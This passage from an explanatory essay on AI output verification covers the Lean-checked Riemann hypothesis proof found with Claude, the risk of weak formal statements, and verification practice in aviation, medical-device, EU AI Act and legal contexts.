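Mathematics provides the clearest case of a specification and a check working together. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, and there was no conventional paper to read.

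The specification, by contrast, is one line long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In standard notation it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where ζ has no ordinary value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the line. It was in Mathlib well before the proof existed, so Claude did not write the standard others would use to judge its work.

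The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately, using four criteria:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this and obtained the same exported proof.
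- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that depended only on Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

In terms of the earlier definition, the checkers established that the output fits the specification, and the experts who vetted the statement gave reason to believe that any output that fits it is acceptable. Neither would have been enough alone. Mathematicians have had an exact statement of the hypothesis since the nineteenth century, but its completeness did not show whether any particular attempt at a proof was right.

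Checking the proof was also far faster than reading it. Sutherland reports that the checker nanoda verified the whole proof in 28 minutes on a powerful computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Nobody had to estimate how often Claude's proofs are correct, because the checkers tested this proof directly.

Proof checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers, reasoning that two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

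But all the checkers work from the same statement, so they can all agree even if it is the wrong one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would be noticed, because no proof of the statement could pass the check.

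A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can pass every check. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

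Formal specifications can also be too long to vet with confidence. The Xena post describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Riemann statement is short only because people had already written and reviewed the definitions behind it.

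Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks without finding an error, and has also begun a guide to the argument for human readers. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Someone who wanted an explanation as well as a correct result would need a different specification, and no program could check the output against it as neatly.

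Few tasks allow a check this strong. A program can confirm that a discharge letter lists every drug in the patient's record, but it cannot prove that the letter will make sense to the patient. The manager could still divide the work the same way, with experts agreeing on the requirements in advance, software checking the exact ones, and clinicians checking the rest.

### What high-stakes fields ask for

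Aviation relies heavily on specifications and still requires tests of what engineers build from them. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets objectives, activities that meet them and the evidence a developer must produce, according to *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that every piece of source code must trace back to a detailed requirement, and each detailed requirement to a higher-level one. Developers must also base their tests on the requirements. The amount of testing grows with the harm a failure could cause, and software with no effect on safety needs none.

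Under DO-178C, once the software has passed its tests, engineers also measure which parts of the code those tests never exercised. They can then add tests for those parts, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. The untested code may also do something nobody asked for, which engineers would not learn by rereading the requirements.

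Aviation relies on flight computers without anyone reviewing each command, because the program is fixed and is examined before the aircraft flies, with its code traced to individual requirements. The same tracing is impossible for a language model, which has no lines of code that correspond to single requirements. Its provider may also replace the model within months.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation*, from 2002, calls for evidence that the specifications match users' needs and the intended use, and separate evidence that the software consistently meets those specifications. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does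 not cover software that advises patients, who would find such a review much harder, as the participants in Bean and colleagues' study did.

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for instructions, human oversight and accuracy for makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. A maker that provides good instructions must still meet the oversight and accuracy requirements.

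These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Searching for each case in a legal database would have exposed the problem. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But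 before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors.
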